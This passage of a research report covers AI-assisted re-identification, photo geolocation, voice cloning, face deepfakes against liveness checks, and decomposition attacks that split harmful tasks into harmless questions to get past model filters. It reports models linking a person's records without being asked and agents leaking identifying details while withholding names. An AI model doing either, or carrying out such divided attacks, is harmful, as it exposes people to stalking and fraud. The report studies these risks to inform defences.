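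A model can also identify someone without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one anonymous and one not, with only one person appearing in both. They then asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 77% of these tasks and GPT-5 in 13%.

### Facts and places in photographs

A profile can do harm even before it includes the person's name. Lermen and colleagues cite a system called AutoProfiler that extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with a reported accuracy of 85% to 92%. Someone who knows an account owner's city, job and illness can already target that person with a scam.

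Photographs add to such profiles. The five photographs in the opening example would show rooms, streets and clothes as well as a face. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) used 2,510 images of 251 people, about ten each, and reports that models could build detailed profiles from such collections, including age, sex, location and personality. The personality claims are more doubtful, since people often get a different personality type when they retake a test.

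*MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 models that handle both images and text, and concluded that the privacy risk comes more from reasoning than from perception. This fits the large gain from checking candidates in the LinkedIn experiment. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) likewise cites studies in which combining signals from several images produced increasingly detailed profiles.

Whether a model has "located" a photograph depends on how close its guess must be. *VeilLens* (2026) scores guesses at five distances, from 0.5 km for a city block to 100 km for a region, and treats anything within 10 km as a privacy failure. Going from 10 km to 0.5 km shrinks the search area 400-fold, so a guess that names the right city may still not be precise enough to find an address. Such a guess becomes more dangerous if the person's posts also mention a school or a gym.

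A face search engine takes a picture of a face and looks for other pictures of the same person online. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a search through a billion photographs would return about 100,000 strangers. Such an engine therefore needs a far stricter threshold, and its users should treat the results as leads. But one correct result may be a staff page or a news story with the person's name on it. Some laws ban scraping faces from the web to build face search databases.

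### What protection costs

Organisations that publish interviews or chat logs usually mask names, places and other obvious identifiers. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compared this masking with stronger methods on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an agent had already linked to a person or a small group. Three models then tried to re-identify the speakers. The table gives the range of their results and the share of research content that survived anonymisation.

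| Method | Still identified, of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar details | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model, with a brief instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting to hide eight standard attributes | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the authors' own tool | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA does well because it first looks for the details that could identify this speaker, then rewrites only the passages that contain them. It still loses about a quarter of the content, and a stronger model might identify people whom these three missed.

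Another option is to insert false details, which cut the models' average success rate from 75% to 34% in Wen and Li's tests. However, several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. This method also leaves researchers with partly false data.

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast anyone can download posts, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. These limits would also hinder academics and archivists, and they would not affect copies that others have already made.

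AI companies can instruct their models not to identify people. Ko and colleagues tested this instruction on tasks that asked for a named person's record. Claude 4.5's linkage rate fell from 98% to 3%, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's linkage rate fell from 85% to 2%, while the share of tasks it completed fell only from 87% to 82%.

Even when an agent withholds a name, it may have identified the person, and its answer may still help others do so. With a similar instruction in Wen and Li's tests, the agent had retrieved the right name in 37% of the cases where it gave none, and 58% of those answers still described the person's distinguishing details. Two of their five best set-ups used freely downloadable models, which anyone can run without a company's instructions or monitoring. For photographs, *Where on Earth?* (2025) proposes teaching models when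 to decline requests for a precise location. Such refusals would also turn away people who have forgotten where they took a holiday picture.

Individuals have fewer good options. Rewriting messages in a neutral style barely helped in Pham and colleagues' tests, probably because the subject matter stayed the same and every conversation had to escape detection. Opening a new account is not enough either. Lermen and colleagues split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into two parts a year apart, and still linked the two parts for about a third of the users at 99% precision.

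The film results suggest that people can make themselves harder to identify by keeping specific details, and whole subjects, from appearing in more than one of their accounts. But then they can't talk freely about the things they care about. Narayanan and Shmatikov pointed out that this restriction gets worse after a first identification, because someone whose full film history has leaked can't safely discuss those films under any new name.

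Deleting the hidden data that a camera stores with each photograph has almost no downside and removes any exact coordinates. Street signs and plants in the background can still hint at the location, though, and cropping them out may remove the reason for sharing the picture.

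## Copying a voice from short recordings

A voice recording can help someone identify or impersonate the speaker. The twenty-second recording in the opening example matters mostly for impersonation. How useful it would be to an impostor depends on whether the copied voice has to convince a bank's software or a relative on the phone.

### How software compares two voices

A voice verification system uses a neural network to turn each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice, and then compares the embeddings. Developers train the network on recordings labelled by speaker, so that recordings of the same person get similar embeddings, whatever the person is saying, and recordings of different people get dissimilar ones. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested six such networks, whose embeddings had between 192 and 512 numbers.

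Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two lists are. The system multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by both lists' lengths (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares). A result of 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each list has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. A bank's system checks the cosine similarity against its threshold.

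Developers choose the threshold by testing it on genuine users and on other people. Suppose strangers nearly always score below 0.4 and genuine users score between 0.6 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 would separate them almost perfectly. But the strangers in such tests are zero-effort impostors, who use their own voices. A cloning system is designed to reproduce one particular voice, including many of the features that the network picks up, so a good clone scores close to the genuine speaker. Testing more human impostors would make the false acceptance rate more precise, but it wouldn't show how often the system accepts clones.

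### Clones against a threshold set for people

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained three freely available cloning systems on the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers. They tested the cloned speech on a verifier with a threshold set to let in only 1 human impostor in 10,000. The verifier accepted 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the speech from the three systems. The clones' average similarity to the real speakers was between 0.56 and 0.68, close to the 0.6 to 0.8 typical of two real recordings of one person.

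The paper's abstract refers to "very small samples", but the team used 20 minutes of speech per person, sixty times as long as the recording in the opening example, so the result is not evidence about clips of a few seconds. The abstract also mentions commercial verifiers, but the verifier described in the paper is a research model that the team trained itself. The study shows that a verifier can have a very low false acceptance rate for people and a very high one for clones, but a particular bank can't use it to estimate its own rate.

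The evidence for short clips is only indirect. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* compared seven systems that each copied a voice from a single reference clip. The clones' average similarity ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, measured with a network of the same design as Hong and colleagues' verifier. This range overlaps with the scores of the 20-minute clones, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the two teams used different recordings and may have trained their networks differently. Nobody checked the short-clip clones against a bank's threshold.

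### How much speech a clone needs

In two of the systems described earlier, similarity levels off with about 4 seconds of speech in one and 6 to 8 seconds in the other. A third, the Turkish system described in *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026), kept improving for longer. Its "instant" clones copy a voice from one recording without further training. Average similarity was 0.56 with 5 seconds of speech and between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With longer recordings, the output deteriorated sharply. Errors in an automatic transcript equalled 47% of the characters in the text with 60 seconds of speech and 90% with 120 seconds. The test covered only four speakers.

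The point where similarity levels off may depend more on the system than on the voice. The system that stopped improving at 4 seconds had trained with reference clips no longer than that, so it had never learned to use more. Other systems may benefit more from extra speech. Saygili and colleagues also offer clones made by training part of the model on one to five minutes of a person's speech. For four speakers, these clones reached an average similarity of 0.77, compared with 0.65 for instant clones. More speech didn't always help, though. One speaker's clone scored 0.72 when trained on 78 seconds and 0.68 on 580 seconds, perhaps because the shorter recording came from the same session as the test.

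The gain is still front-loaded, with most of it coming from the early seconds. A stranger trying to pass the company's own voice check scored 0.20. If that is a fair baseline, 5 seconds of speech already covers about four-fifths of the distance between a stranger's score and that of the best instant clone. A service that released at most three clips of a person, or an AI model that became cautious at the fourth request, would therefore step in after most of the gain.

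The important decision is therefore whether to hand over the first clip, and it matters only for people whose voices aren't already public. In January 2024, tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the state's primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a magician made the audio for $150. Limiting new recordings could not have prevented the call, because so many of the president's speeches were already online.

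### What listeners hear

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes between telling whether a voice is artificial and recognizing whose voice it is. A relative who gets an unexpected call for help will mostly be thinking about whose voice they are hearing.

In two studies, listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether both came from the same person. Barrington and colleagues used the voices of 220 volunteers, and Tang and Groh used those of 100 public figures. The table shows how often listeners answered "same person". The first column gives the median listener's rate, and the second gives the share of all responses.

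| Pair of recordings | Volunteers (304 listeners) | Public figures (1,290 listeners) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

In both studies, listeners accepted a clone about 85% as often as a genuine second recording. The acceptance rates themselves differed widely between the studies, for clones and real recordings alike. The public figures were probably harder to match because their recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, while the volunteers all recorded themselves with the same web app.

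Unlike Hong and colleagues' test, Tang and Groh's provides evidence about short clips. They made each clone from a single recording, and the recordings averaged less than 12 seconds. But in 78% of the trials, the listener could not name the person speaking. People match familiar voices more accurately, so a daughter might notice a flaw that a stranger would miss, but she would be hearing the voice over a phone line, possibly while frightened.

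People do little better than chance at telling whether a voice is real. Barrington and colleagues found that a separate group of 300 listeners correctly labelled 60.8% of clones and 67.4% of real voices, where guessing would get 50%. Longer clips helped somewhat. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played 40 human voices and their clones to 50 people, who called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices 62%. In a second experiment with another 50 people, the figures were 70% and 72%. Neither difference was statistically significant. These clones had some advantages, because the team made them from about four minutes of speech and removed two possible clues, breaths and background noise, from all the recordings. An earlier study of more than 1,200 people, summarised in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, found 73% accuracy,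 but its samples came from older collections of synthetic speech.

Software and listeners aren't always fooled by the same voice clones. Tang and Groh worked out how similarity scores relate to listeners' answers for real recordings. When they applied that relationship to synthetic voices, it fitted less well, and people answered "same person" less often than high scores predicted. A bank's software might therefore accept a clone that would sound wrong to an employee. Tang and Groh suggest training a second model on listeners' judgments to catch such cases, though this would not stop clones that fool both software and listeners.

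### Voice as a password

NIST's 2025 rules don't allow voice comparison for logging in to US government services, but banks have been slower to give it up. The trade publication ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that voice had gained a reputation as one of the most vulnerable biometrics. In American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, bankers acknowledge the threat from cloned voices and say they are working on additional checks. Yet Shearman's *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* (2026) describes voice authentication as still widely deployed in finance and public services. *Scam of the day* (2026), a post on the consumer blog Scamicide, complains that many banks offer it and call it safe. The last two sources, a commentary and a blog post, agree with each other but are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

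In July 2026 the European Central Bank told euro-area banks to have a plan by 31 October for dealing with AI-enabled attacks, according to Yubico's *What the European Central Bank's October 2026 AI cyber mandate means for bank identity security*. Yubico, which sells login hardware, advises banks to start with staff logins and call-centre checks. This is Yubico's own advice and doesn't show that the central bank has ruled on voice passwords.

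Hong and colleagues recommend combining voice with other factors, such as a device the customer holds. If the second factor stops 990 of 1,000 impostors who have a voice clone, 10 get through. Adding a voice check that accepts 83% of clones would reduce that number to about 8, and one that accepts 43% would reduce it to about 4, assuming the two checks fail independently. The voice check helps a little, but the other factor has to be strong enough to work on its own.

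Calling back doesn't depend on how the caller sounds. An employee or a relative hangs up and dials a number they had before the call. This takes a few minutes, and it can delay a genuine customer who has lost their phone or changed their number. It also works only if people do it when a call seems urgent, so a bank would do better to require it for certain transactions than to rely on employees to become suspicious.

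### Detecting synthetic speech

A bank could also run a detector on incoming calls. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the best detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on speech from the three cloning systems used to produce its training data. On 326 clips that included speech from eight unfamiliar systems, the rate rose to 24.84%. At that rate, the detector would reject about 39 of the 157 real clips and accept about 42 of the 169 synthetic ones. Switching from Mandarin, the training language, to English raised the rate much less, to 3.48% and 4.59% on two test sets. Background noise raised it to 16.24%, but training on noisy recordings brought it down to 2.55%.

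Training detectors on new cloning systems also helps, but developers have to keep repeating it. In *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026) calculated upper limits on how often a detector would mistake synthetic speech for real. Across six speech generators, the limits ranged from 14% to 52%. After further training on samples from each generator, they fell to between 6% and 27%. The limits are cautious, so the true error rates may be much lower.

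Even the detector with the 0.83% error rate would produce mostly false alarms if clones were rare. If 10 of 10,000 calls used a clone, it would flag nearly all 10 along with about 83 genuine callers, so only about 11% of the flagged calls would be clones. A detector with the error rate for unfamiliar systems would flag 7 or 8 clones and almost 2,500 genuine callers. A bank could reasonably use the first detector to decide whom to call back, but the second would send a quarter of its customers through that extra check.

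### Consent checks at cloning companies

A company that sells voice cloning can try to prevent misuse by checking that the speaker agrees before it makes a clone. PatientDesk AI, the company behind Alania-2, requires this check for clones it trains on minutes of speech. The speaker must read a random sentence aloud in a browser within 15 minutes. Software checks the words and compares the voice with the uploaded recordings. The company's service also refuses to synthesise any sentence that a speaker has yet to read for the check.

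Saygili and colleagues report that the voice comparison rejects 0.5% of genuine readings and accepts 0.45% of impostor pairs. The rejection rate is less certain than it looks because it comes from only 84 pairs of recordings. A single rejection would already be 1.2%, so the 0.5% must be some kind of estimate rather than a simple count. The acceptance rate comes from 2,460 pairs of different people. Because these impostors were all human, the test, like a bank's threshold, doesn't show how often a cloned voice would be accepted. The random sentence is meant to show that the speaker is present, which a voice match can't establish.

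The company's instant clones have no such check. Users only have to state that they have the speaker's consent, and the company keeps a record of the statement. Clones that need only seconds of speech therefore have a weaker safeguard than those that need minutes. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge this gap and plan to add live checks for instant clones. The service labels its output as AI-generated, but the label is in data that accompanies the audio, so someone listening on the phone would never see it. The service doesn't yet watermark the sound itself.

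Freely downloadable systems, like the three that Hong and colleagues used, can be run without going through a company that could ask for consent. Live checks can also shut out people with a good reason to clone a voice. Someone who has lost the ability to speak may want a synthetic voice made from old recordings, but they can't read a new sentence aloud to prove the voice is theirs.

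## Copying a face from several photographs

An impostor usually needs a copied face that moves, because banks and other services check for depth and movement. Having several photographs used to help in a way that having one could not. Generators can now work from a single photograph, and in recent tests, adding more improved the copy only modestly.

### Why a flat picture failed

Software can tell a printed portrait from a real head by checking whether it blinks or smiles on request, or by how its features shift when the phone moves. If a camera moves sideways by a distance b, a point at distance Z appears to shift by an angle of about b/Z. Suppose the tip of someone's nose is 40 cm from the phone and their ears are 52 cm away. When the phone moves 5 cm sideways, the nose shifts by 5/40, or 0.125 radians, and the ears by 5/52, or 0.096, so the nose moves about 30% further across the image.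 On a printed portrait the nose and ears are equally far from the phone, so they shift together.

Copying a face's depth requires knowing the shape of the head, and much of that shape can't be determined from a front view. A long nose and a short one can look almost the same from the front. A single view also hides parts of the surface. *AnyID* (2026), which describes a video generator, gives the example of a mole on one side of the nose. A second picture from another angle can reveal both the length of the nose and the mole.

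### The 2016 experiment

In *Virtual U*, Xu, Price and colleagues (2016) built moving 3D models of 20 volunteers' faces from pictures posted online and tried them on five commercial face login systems. Four of the systems each accepted between 11 and 17 of the 20 models (55% to 85%), and the fifth accepted none. The method worked against all five when the models were built from studio-quality pictures of the volunteers.

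The fifth system's results suggest that the quality of the pictures mattered at least as much as their number. For most people at the time, one sharp portrait probably posed more risk than a few more blurry snapshots. The sample was too small to rank the other four systems reliably, and success rates from ten years ago are weak evidence about products now on sale. Xu and colleagues concluded that checks relying only on colour images and camera motion would stay vulnerable unless they added other verifiable data. An infrared depth sensor could supply such data.

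### What extra pictures add now

Copying a face no longer requires several photographs. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, write that a single public photo is enough for a program that swaps faces in live video. Their experiment didn't test this, because one of the two programs they used had four pictures per person and the other had ready-made face models. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025), which proposes a defence for online customer checks, also assumes the impostor has only the portrait from the victim's identity document.

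*Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025) describes a small simulation in which fake videos, each made from one image, passed a liveness check. The researchers wrote the check themselves, and it looked only for blinks and eye movements, so the result doesn't show that a commercial check would fail.

Generators need fewer pictures because they have learned from other people's faces. *FFAvatar* (Yao, Xian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that was trained on 15,204 video clips and starts from a general template of the human head. The system fills in plausible detail for whatever a picture doesn't show. More pictures replace some of that guesswork with the person's real features.

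Yao and colleagues measured how much this helps. In the table below, identity similarity is the cosine similarity between a face recognition network's embeddings of the copy and the real person. The other two columns are error scores, so lower is better.

| Pictures used | Identity similarity | Visual error | Expression error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.817 | 0.108 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.852 | 0.091 | 0.094 |
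| 8 | 0.861 | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| 16 | 0.872 | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| 32 | 0.874 | 0.077 | 0.078 |

One picture gave 93% of the highest similarity score, and using four closed 61% of the remaining gap. Extra pictures improved facial expressions more than identity. The error in expressions fell by 28% between one picture and eight, then hardly changed.

These pictures were frames from a single video of each person, so they probably differed less in angle than five deliberately chosen photographs would. A second test used recordings from several cameras at once, and going from one view to eight reduced the visual error for unseen angles by 19%, from 0.121 to 0.098.

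*AnyID* reports an even smaller benefit. Its test set had four portraits and a short video for each of 50 celebrities, and the extra references raised the average similarity score from 72.38 to 73.22. The gain might be larger for unknown people, because the underlying generator's training data may have included these celebrities.

Averages can hide a weakness at particular angles. *Arc2Avatar* (2025) found that some single-picture methods copy the front view closely but produce obvious faults in other views. A check that requires people to turn their heads therefore tests such a copy where it is weakest.

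These similarity scores suggest that, as with voice recordings, the first few photographs provide most of the gain, so a website or an AI model that became cautious only at the fourth or fifth would again be too late to prevent it. The scores don't show how often a copy would get past a bank, because nobody compared them with a bank's threshold.

### Faces collected through ordinary-looking requests

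Some criminals get the material by asking the victim for it. GoldPickaxe, a family of malware that security researchers first described in 2024, posed as apps from banks and government offices in Thailand and Vietnam. It collected face recordings and identity documents and intercepted text messages, according to the Bangkok Post's *Trojan attacks zero in on Thailand*. Real banks ask for face recordings and documents, and many send login codes by text, so the victim had little reason to suspect any one step. Together, the recordings, documents and messages could be enough to get into an account.

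The timing probably helped the criminals. Thailand announced a policy on facial verification in March 2023, to take effect by July, and researchers found the earliest traces of the malware's face recording in October. By then, customers had reason to expect a request for a face scan that would have seemed suspicious a year earlier.

Infosecurity Magazine's *GoldPickaxe Trojan Blends Biometrics Theft and Deepfakes to Scam Banks* reports that Thai police confirmed that criminals had installed banking apps on their own phones and used captured face scans to enter victims' accounts. The press learned of the confirmation from Group-IB, the security company that discovered the GoldPickaxe malware. Bangkok Post quotes a Group-IB analyst saying that the number of victims and the total losses are unknown. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes a Vietnamese victim who lost $40,000 in a scam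 that involved a face scan, but Group-IB only suspected that GoldPickaxe was responsible.

*GoldFactory / GoldPickaxe* (July 2026), an advisory from the Bangladeshi government's computer emergency team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, warned that a new version of the malware was spreading. It puts the average loss to victims of the group behind the malware at $1,700 per successful case, a figure from companies tracking the group, not from court or police records.

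Lenders have also been targets. In August 2023, Hong Kong police arrested nine people suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000, or about US$25,600. A June 2024 reply by the Hong Kong Government describes this as the territory's first detected case of AI face-swapping.

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design firm, joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues, then sent fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers, Fortune (2024) reported. According to *Deepfake scam video cost company $26M*, Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prerecorded the fakes using public video and audio, and that the fakes never interacted with the victim.

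Paying people for pictures of their faces and documents would produce the same material without malware. Police have published much less evidence of this than of GoldPickaxe. Payment isn't a warning sign in itself, since researchers also pay for face pictures, including to test liveness checks. Unlike a malware victim, a seller knows the pictures are being collected, but may not know how the buyer will use them. If the seller agrees to complete the identity check in person, the face and the document are both genuine, so there are no copies for a test to detect.

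### How well liveness checks work

Liveness checks either passively analyse an ordinary selfie or video or actively require the person to do something, such as turn their head.

In a test for the US Department of Homeland Security, few liveness detection systems both stopped enough attacks and accepted enough genuine users. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes results from March 2026 for six active and 12 passive systems. Eight passive systems met the department's limit on rejecting genuine users, but only one stopped enough attacks. It accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three active systems stopped enough attacks. One of them stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit. Another met every requirement, accepting 3.3% of attacks and rejecting 4.8%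 of genuine users, but took an average of 23 seconds.

In an October 2026 study, Firc and colleagues tested whether random gestures make live face swaps easier to detect. Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions. In 36 they appeared as themselves, and in the other 72 one of two publicly available programs replaced their face with someone else's. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then made five, six or nine gestures in random order. A detector that had not been trained on output from either program scored how suspicious the video looked.

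The researchers summarise the scores as an AUC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 during the gestures, which means the detector misranked about 12 in 100 such pairs without movement and about 1 in 100 with it.

Some of that improvement may come from having more video, since the first score uses a single two-second segment and the second averages at least five gestures. No single type of gesture clearly did better than holding still. One type made detection worse against one of the programs, with an AUC of 0.840 compared with 0.910 for holding still, perhaps because that program already had a feature for handling such gestures. A service that picks its gestures once and never retests them could end up with some that inconvenience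 customers without stopping impostors.

The complete system, which also required people to finish every gesture in time, accepted 2 of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few attacks tested, the true share accepted could be close to 10%, so the study can't show that the system would meet a limit like NIST's 7%. The team also left out sessions in which someone ran out of time, so the rejections don't include genuine users who were too slow.

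Fake sessions took a median of about one second longer to complete each gesture. This delay was a weak signal on its own, with an AUC of 0.732. It partly reflects the time the programs need to process the video, so it may shrink as computers get faster.

### Checking that the video comes from a camera

Someone can also send fake video directly to a login app, bypassing the camera. Security researchers call this an injection attack. Tests with masks, screens and printed photographs don't cover it, and a liveness check that analyzes only the picture may accept the video if the fake is good enough.

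Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues at Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan, tried to detect such attacks from the camera's behavior alone (*Virtual camera detection*, 2025). They had data from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. Their system rejected 14.6% of genuine users when set to let through 10% of attacks, 68.3% when set to let through 1%, and 91.7% when set to let through 0.1%.

The strictest figure is very uncertain because the team kept only a fifth of the sessions, about 560 attacks, for the final test, and 0.1% of 560 is less than one. But the result at 1% is bad enough to rule out using this check alone to block people. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues recommend it as one layer among several and report that training on more data improved it.

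As with the voice detectors, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare, even at the loosest of the three settings. Adding checks stops more attacks but also rejects more genuine users. If a service combined this check with the gesture system from the October study, and the two made errors independently, about 0.3% of attacks would get past both, but 24% of genuine users would fail at least one. The service could avoid many of those wrongful rejections by following a failure with another check instead of a final refusal.

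Other proposals rely on traces that are hard to fake. Every camera sensor leaves a faint pattern in its pictures, and in the simulation of selfie banking, the fakes that had passed the liveness check failed a comparison with this pattern. This check would need a way to handle customers who buy a new phone. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) instead uses the small movements of a phone in someone's hand, which a fake feed may lack or get wrong. Its tests used stand-ins for real attacks and don't fully evaluate injection detection.

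Buyers may soon have better information about these products. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* reports that a European standard for identity checks now requires independent testing of injection detection. Without such tests, a bank must rely largely on what the seller chooses to measure.

### The people whom the checks reject

Most people who take a liveness check are who they say they are, so even a low rate of false rejections affects many of them. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often nine commercial passive systems rejected genuine users. The study, sponsored by Homeland Security, paid 634 volunteers to take selfies on three models of phone. The sellers had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users, and a system met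 the benchmark if it rejected fewer than 3% on every phone.

| Conditions | Systems that met the benchmark | Estimated rejections by a typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding the person | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Similar brightness, with an app guiding the person | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff guiding the person | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

The phone mattered almost as much as the system. In low light, one system rejected 66% of people using an iPhone 14 but only 4% of those using a Samsung Galaxy S22. It rejected none of them in office light, so a buyer who tested it only in an office would have missed the problem. The study didn't test people using an app alone in a dark room, which is probably common at home in the evening and might be worse than either condition separately.

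Howard and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks the systems stopped, so a system may have done well here by being lenient. They warn that complaints from genuine customers may push a service to loosen its settings, which would let in more impostors even in good light.

Active checks may be harder for older people to pass. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* relays one company's account of an earlier Homeland Security test, in which most active systems rejected older users significantly more often. Paravision (2026), which made the only successful passive system in the newer test, reports a similar problem with some active systems there. Both companies sell passive systems and benefit from this comparison, but the pattern is plausible because a stiff neck or poor eyesight makes it harder to turn and hold a pose on time.

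A service can rely less on the face by asking for something that photographs don't contain. Some identity checks read the chip in a passport or identity card, which someone with only a picture of the document can't supply. A separate device that the customer has already registered offers the same protection. BGD e-GOV CIRT also advises services to watch for the same face video or document picture in several accounts. This requires comparing applications, and it would miss an impostor who used each face only once.

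People whom the automatic check rejects need another way to prove who they are. A video call with an employee is convenient, but an impostor could show the employee the same kind of fake video that the software checks for. For its most sensitive digital certificates, BGD e-GOV CIRT recommends supervised or in-person checks. An office visit rules out fake video but is very hard for people who live far away or have trouble travelling, including some of the older customers the software rejected.

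## Harmful tasks divided into harmless questions

Answers from an AI model can add up to the knowledge or finished work that a harmful task requires. Decomposition attacks divide such a task into harmless-looking questions. Several research teams have found that these attacks can get useful help from a model that reliably refuses the whole task.

Most safety tests record whether a model refuses a harmful request or produces a forbidden answer, so they miss harmful tasks divided into harmless questions. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring what the asker has learned. It distinguishes someone who tries to force a forbidden output from someone who only wants to draw a conclusion from the model's answers, and who may succeed without the model producing anything forbidden.

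### Measuring what the answers give away

Take a multiple-choice question whose right answer would be harmful to know. Before asking the model anything, a person thinks the right option has some probability of being correct. After a series of harmless-looking questions, that probability may be higher. Glukhov and colleagues score the leakage as

p(after) × log(p(after) / p(before))

The logarithm measures how much the person's belief in the right answer has grown. Multiplying it by the final belief gives little weight to gains that still leave the person almost certain to be wrong. The table shows three cases, using natural logarithms.

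| Belief before | Belief after | Logarithm alone | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.92 | −0.09 |

Without the weighting, the second case would look worse than the first, although the person in it still has less than a 1% chance of choosing the right answer. In the third case, the replies were misleading, and the score is negative.

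The score excludes what the person already knew, so the same answers can leak different amounts of information to different people. Someone who started at 0.8 and finished at 0.9 would score only 0.11. A service rarely knows how much a customer knew beforehand, so it can't calculate the score for real conversations. Researchers can, because they replace the person with a small AI model and read the probabilities it assigns to each option.

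An earlier version of the paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues' *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), reports average scores for biology questions that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. Divided questions leaked 0.95 to one small model and 0.59 to another, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to make a model answer something it would normally refuse. Someone whose belief starts at 0.25 scores 0.95 by raising it to about 0.81, and 0.43 by raising it to about 0.55. Divided questions also leaked more on chemistry, though for one of the two small models the difference could have been due to chance. The published version used 744 questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, and again found that divided questions leaked more than the jailbreak.

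These experiments show that information can leak past a filter, but not that dividing a task gets someone more than asking an ordinary chatbot directly would. The questions came from WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking, and the experts who wrote them had not considered them explicitly dangerous. Leading models usually answer WMDP questions when asked directly, and the obstacle in the experiments was a filter that the researchers had added.

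### A limit on the total, and what it costs

Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each reply leaks at most ε on average, k replies leak at most k × ε plus a term that depends on how the replies relate to one another. This term is zero if, once the harmful answer is fixed, one reply gives no further information about the others.

The earlier example of a secret split into three digits shows why the extra term is needed. Each digit reveals nothing by itself, so a service that added up the leakage of each digit would get a total of zero. Together, the three digits raise someone's belief in the right answer from 0.1 to 1, a leakage of 2.30 that comes entirely from the extra term. Adding up individual leaks therefore works when leakage accumulates steadily but fails completely for a pure threshold pattern.

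Even in the simple additive case, keeping total leakage low can require a model to withhold most of its answers. The 2024 version describes a model that gives its real answer only some of the time and otherwise returns something useless, such as an empty reply. Suppose ten answers may leak 0.5 in total, or 0.05 each. If the worst single answer could leak 1, the model can give its real answer to each question only 0.05/1, or 5%, of the time.

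Honest users get the same treatment as attackers, because the model can't distinguish between them. On the questions this method covers, the model would lose 95% of its usefulness. Someone who asked ten such questions would have a 60% chance of getting no answer at all. The limit also applies only to the average. About 40% of attackers would still get at least one real answer, and that answer might be the one that leaks the most.

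To set the 5%, a company would have to know the worst possible leak over every question and every level of prior knowledge, which nobody can calculate for a large language model. The percentage also depends heavily on this value. A worst leak of 0.1 would let the model answer half the time, and one of 0.05 or less would let it answer every time.

The approach borrows from differential privacy, which hides one person's record while leaving the overall statistics useful. Here, though, honest users may want the same knowledge that the limit is supposed to withhold. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, under any method that meets such a limit, an honest user can learn a lot only if what they want to know is sufficiently separate from the harmful knowledge, or if the replies also steer attackers towards harmless conclusions. A biologist who needs the same facts as an attacker gets little from either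 exception.

### Test questions that can show uplift

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of uplift. The paper belongs to the same project as *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, mentioned at the start. The attacker in the test has a weak model that is free to download and answers anything, and a strong model that refuses harmful requests.

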